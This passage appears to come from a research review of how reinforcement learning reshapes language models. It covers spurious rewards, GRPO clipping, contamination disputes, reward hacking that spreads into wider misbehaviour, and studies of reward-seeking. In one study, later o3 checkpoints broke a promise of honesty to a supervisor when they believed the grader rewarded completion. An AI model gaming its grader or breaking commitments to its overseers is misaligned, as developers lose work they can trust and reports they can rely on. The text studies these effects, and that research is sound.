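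This is direct evidence that the organization of existing features affects how far a change made by fine-tuning spreads. The order of practice may not be the only cause, because the networks that began with an uneven mix were also trained on more copy-last examples overall. Only 22 of the 100 networks given equal practice learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 of the others. The fine-tuning used labelled examples and specified which task to refuse, so it did not test which of two goals a network learns when both fit its training equally well.

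## Reinforcement learning on large language models: what the reward changes and what it keeps

If every behaviour earned the same reward, any change during training would have to come from the starting model or the training algorithm. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Spurious Rewards* by training language models on mathematics problems with random rewards. Some of the models got much better at mathematics.

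### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Normally, an automatic check gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Shao and colleagues replaced this rule with several others and kept the rest of the training the same. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before reward training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in the standard MATH-500 test.

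| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each response had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, mostly performed about the same or worse after training with random and incorrect rewards, although both OLMo models improved substantially with correct ones.

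The researchers traced much of this difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. On average across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain in accuracy.

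The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code more often than the mathematics model, in 92% of its answers, but its answers with code were right only 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those without. When Shao and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers, the mathematics model came to use more code and the general model less.

A short calculation shows how one reward can have opposite effects. Suppose a share p of a model's responses have some trait, and each round of training copies responses in proportion to their reward. The Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies to language models, then gives the change in p as

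p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/r̄

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without the trait, and r̄ is the average over all responses. If the reward is for correct answers, one round raises the mathematics model's use of code from 65% to 80% and lowers the general model's from 92% to 88%. The direction depends on how well each model could already reason in code.

Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the gains by making models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Without any further training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, close to the 65.0% the model reached after 150 steps of random rewards. The same sentence cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

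In another experiment, only answers without Python could earn a reward. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code was not the only useful habit that training could strengthen. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, and those answers were usually wrong. It got worse when rewarded for a boxed answer alone, but gained 8.9 points when the answer also had to contain no code.

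### How a random reward can strengthen a habit

With a random reward, r₁ and r₀ are equal on average, so the Price equation predicts no change. Shao and colleagues found an explanation in GRPO, the training algorithm they used. GRPO samples several responses to each question and gives each an advantage, A, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. With random rewards, A averages zero for every kind of response.

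But GRPO also limits how much it changes the model in one update. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability the token had when the model wrote the response. If this ratio is r, the algorithm maximizes

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" replaces r with the nearest limit if r is outside the range. Once r rises above 1 + ε, a positive A has no further effect, but a negative A still pushes the probability down. Once r falls below 1 − ε, only a positive A has an effect, and it pushes the probability up.

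Suppose the clipping range ε is 0.2. If random changes raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012, clipping tends to push it back down. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Clipping therefore favors tokens the model already chooses often over rare ones.

When the researchers removed clipping in three ways, code use and accuracy did not rise in the same way over 650 steps. Runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved or got worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the main effect of clipping under random rewards as a change in entropy, which is how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

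Here, equal rewards made a common behaviour more common, whereas in the penalized optimum in the theory section, two behaviours with equal rewards kept their original odds. Predicting the result would require knowing both the model's existing tendencies and how the algorithm treats them.

### The contamination dispute

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that data contamination makes some results of reward training unreliable. If the test questions were in a model's pretraining data, reward training might only make it recall the answers. The paper's experiments include random rewards and an inverted reward, which gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one.

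*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this effect inside the network and identifies layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reward training and right afterwards. This rule partly assumes what the tests are meant to show, because a model can also start getting questions right by switching from plain language to code.

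Shao and colleagues' evidence is mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, so it had not simply memorized the answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the questions with a different story. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random and incorrect rewards each raised its score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, which was written after the models' training data ended, every reward other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One would expect these smaller gains if familiarity with the questions had produced part of the 2024 gain.

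*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training data should not be contaminated, because none of its datasets appear among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument depends on the published list of sources being complete. It also covers only the problems used for reward training, whereas the main worry is about the test questions.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a separate criticism of the starting score, arguing that a model whose reasoning has supposedly improved should at least beat the untrained model when the latter is given a good prompt. Shao's team reports in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards may therefore come from correcting the model's poor response to the default prompt.

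These criticisms weaken the claim that random rewards taught the model mathematics, and Shao and colleagues say in their 2026 revision that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. The criticisms weaken the claim that the starting model determines the effect less, because whether Qwen had memorized answers or learned to reason in code, it had done so before this training began.

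The evidence that pretraining was responsible is indirect. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the same pretraining text as the 7B model, also reasoned well in code, and models within a family generally responded alike. But the families differ in much more than their pretraining text, and Shao and colleagues did not pretrain a version of Qwen without code examples to see whether the effect disappeared.

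### Reverting to pretrained behaviour

A model can also lose what it learned in later training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measures this with compression, since a model needs fewer bits to encode text that it predicts well. Further training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, and the size of the change varies inversely with the size of that dataset. Alignment data is usually tiny compared with pretraining text, so the model tends to forget the alignment data and retain what it learned in pretraining. The paper calls this *elasticity* and reports that it gets stronger with larger models and more pretraining data.

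Elasticity could explain why 5,000 ordinary instructions eliminated the effect of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals. It would also fit the shift back towards the base model that Hunter and colleagues saw while strengthening unrelated traits. But the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the experiments did not follow the effect through all of pretraining and alignment. Elasticity also describes what happens when new training disturbs an earlier result, not a limit on what a reward can teach while it is still in use.

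### When learned cheating spreads

Reward training can change behaviour that it never rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) discusses a November 2025 Anthropic study of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved more in situations unlike those in training. Telling the models during training that cheating was permitted, a method called *inoculation prompting*, reduced this wider misbehaviour even though cheating still earned the same reward.

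If the same cheating earns the same reward but has different side effects, the reward alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that the model already associates forbidden cheating with other bad conduct, perhaps because the two often go together in human writing. For example, suppose 5% of a model's responses come from an untrustworthy character that cheats in 90% of tasks. The rest come from a trustworthy character that cheats in 5% of tasks when it has no permission. If training rewards a response that cheats without permission, there is a 49% chance that the response came from the untrustworthy character, and training strengthens that character's other behaviour too. If the instructions permit cheating and both characters then cheat in 90% of tasks, the chance is 5%, the same as for responses overall.

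Anthropic's persona account describes this kind of process, but other explanations also fit. The model might learn to misbehave only when the permission appears in the prompt, in which case an arbitrary phrase might work as well. O'Brien and colleagues used a "quarantine" token to set up this kind of boundary, although they first gave their model documents explaining what the token meant. A control group could test this by replacing the permission with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

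Højmark and colleagues suggest another explanation, that permission brings the rewarded behaviour closer to the intended one, so training no longer pushes the model to ignore what its developers want. They add that inoculation is only a partial remedy and can itself generalize badly.

Even if existing associations are responsible, they may not come from pretraining. A model has usually been trained as an assistant before reinforcement learning on code begins, and that earlier training could have taught it which actions belong together. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models that had different pretraining but the same assistant training.

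### Siding with the grader

Learning to cheat may also make a model focus more on its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied *reward-seeking*, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is a hard proxy to train away. No training example can provide evidence against "do what the grader rewards", because the grader supplies the reward. A model that always correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward even where the grader is wrong. If the grader is a reward model that inherited a bias from its base model, a reward-seeking model would try to satisfy that bias too.

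To separate the two goals, the researchers taught two copies of a model opposite information about the grader and the developer. One copy trained on synthetic documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and the developer preferred the opposite. The other trained on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described only these preferences, so the model had no AI in the text to imitate.

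If R is how often a model uses a style, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader wants it, developer doesn't) − logit R(developer wants it, grader doesn't)

The logit of a share R is ln(R/(1 − R)), which keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small. A positive result means the model agrees with the grader.

An earlier version of the test failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. The new version prevents this by giving the model beliefs under which two parties want conflicting things. To validate it, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test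 correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

They then tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
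|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion made the early model's odds of breaking the promise about twice as high and the late model's about 68 times as high. The late model could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded.

The trend was similar for harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later in the run followed the grader more on average, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the results changed comparatively little over the run. Reward training therefore seems to have increased the influence of the grader in particular, rather than how much the models learned from the documents in general.

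Reward training probably didn't create the tendency to reason about the grader from nothing, since the model had presumably read about graders and rewards beforehand. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the model discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of its written reasoning at two stages of the o3 run. Even the earlier stage came after some reward training, so the experiment can't show how strong the tendency was immediately after pretraining.

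Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat had a similar effect, raising the model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits the idea that cheating spreads partly because the model learns to pursue the grader's approval.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal representations of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Linear probes could distinguish tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were harder, and the difference between their representations grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. A probe used before reward training would underestimate a feature that grows during training and affects behaviour, which is a problem for any forecast made from the pretrained model alone.

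### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* is an attempt to replace informal arguments about such changes with measurements of the training pressures behind them. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, on several reinforcement learning setups. The variety of the training would be one pressure worth measuring, because *Physics of RL* predicts that it makes reward-seeking more likely.

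A simple count shows why variety could matter. Suppose training is spread evenly over N environments. In each one, the model can succeed either with a habit specific to that environment, which it uses in a share h of its attempts, or with a general strategy, which it uses in a share g. In T attempts overall, the general strategy earns a reward about T × g times, because success in any environment reinforces it. Each specific habit earns a reward only about (T/N) × h times. The general strategy therefore gets more reinforcement than any single habit if

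N > h/g

If the specific habits appear in 1% of attempts and the general strategy in 0.01%, more than 100 environments are enough. If the general strategy starts out ten times rarer, training needs ten times as many environments.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar relation. On a graph with logarithmic scales for starting frequency and variety, a roughly straight line separated the runs in which reward-seeking dominated from those in which it did not. Pretraining still matters in these models because it sets h and g, but a developer can outweigh a large initial difference by adding environments.

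The count ignores overlap between real environments. A habit learned in one may also help in others, so 100 similar coding tasks would count as far fewer than 100. The count also assumes that the general strategy works about as well as the specific habits, but a model that guesses wrongly about its grader would earn less reward than one that simply does the task. In the o3 run, Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary its environments, so the training may have become more effective at teaching reward-seeking for reasons other than variety.

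### Short runs and long ones

The studies of spurious rewards and of the grader involved very different amounts of training. Most of Shao and colleagues' runs lasted 300 steps, and nearly every reward produced a large gain within the first 50. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), large runs now use about a million environments and more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Reinforcement learning now generally takes more computation than pretraining. One of Lambert's examples, the model Beam, was pretrained for less than four weeks on 6,144 processors, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least 1.7 times as much processor time.

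A longer run gives rare behaviours more chances to earn a reward. If a model shows some behaviour once in a million responses, a run of 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once. Beam's run had more than 100 million responses, enough for such a behaviour to appear about 100 times. A short run therefore mostly selects among behaviours that are already common, while a long one can also strengthen rare ones that a developer would be unlikely to see when testing the starting model.

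Reinforcement learning can use a lot of computation and still provide little information, however, because much of the computation goes into writing responses. A reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit, so 100 million such rewards provide at most 100 million bits. If pretraining covered 10 trillion tokens and the model learned only one bit from each, pretraining would still provide 100,000 times as much information. A long reinforcement learning run could therefore change which strategies a model uses while leaving most of its knowledge and concepts as they were after pretraining.

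The two sets of results can therefore both be correct if existing habits matter more early in training and the reward matters more later. Shao and colleagues' runs with correct rewards are a small example. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a habit of using code to solve problems. Its use of code first rose sharply, as it did with incorrect rewards, then gradually fell as the model became better at reasoning in plain language.

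That sequence doesn't establish that goals change in the same way. A method for solving mathematics problems is not a goal, and the reward could distinguish good reasoning from bad. It would be harder to tell whether a pretrained goal persists when another goal earns exactly the same reward, since more training would then provide no direct evidence against the pretrained one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes early differences between models growing rather than gradually losing influence.

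Few public results can distinguish these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues tested stages of o3 that belong to OpenAI and all came from one run, so the study couldn't compare different pretraining. Researchers outside the large companies mostly use smaller models and much shorter runs. The starting point is also becoming harder to define. Lambert notes that developers now include examples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining, and that it is unclear whether any model still begins reinforcement learning having learned little of such reasoning. A habit that seems to come from pretraining may have started in an earlier model's reward training and reached the new model through text the earlier model wrote.

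OpenAI's three models with different midtraining documents would be useful for testing how long such differences last. Researchers could measure how much each model sided with the grader at several points during reinforcement learning. The results should converge as training continues if the documents affected only the early stages, and diverge if early differences reinforced themselves, even though every model received the same kind of reward.
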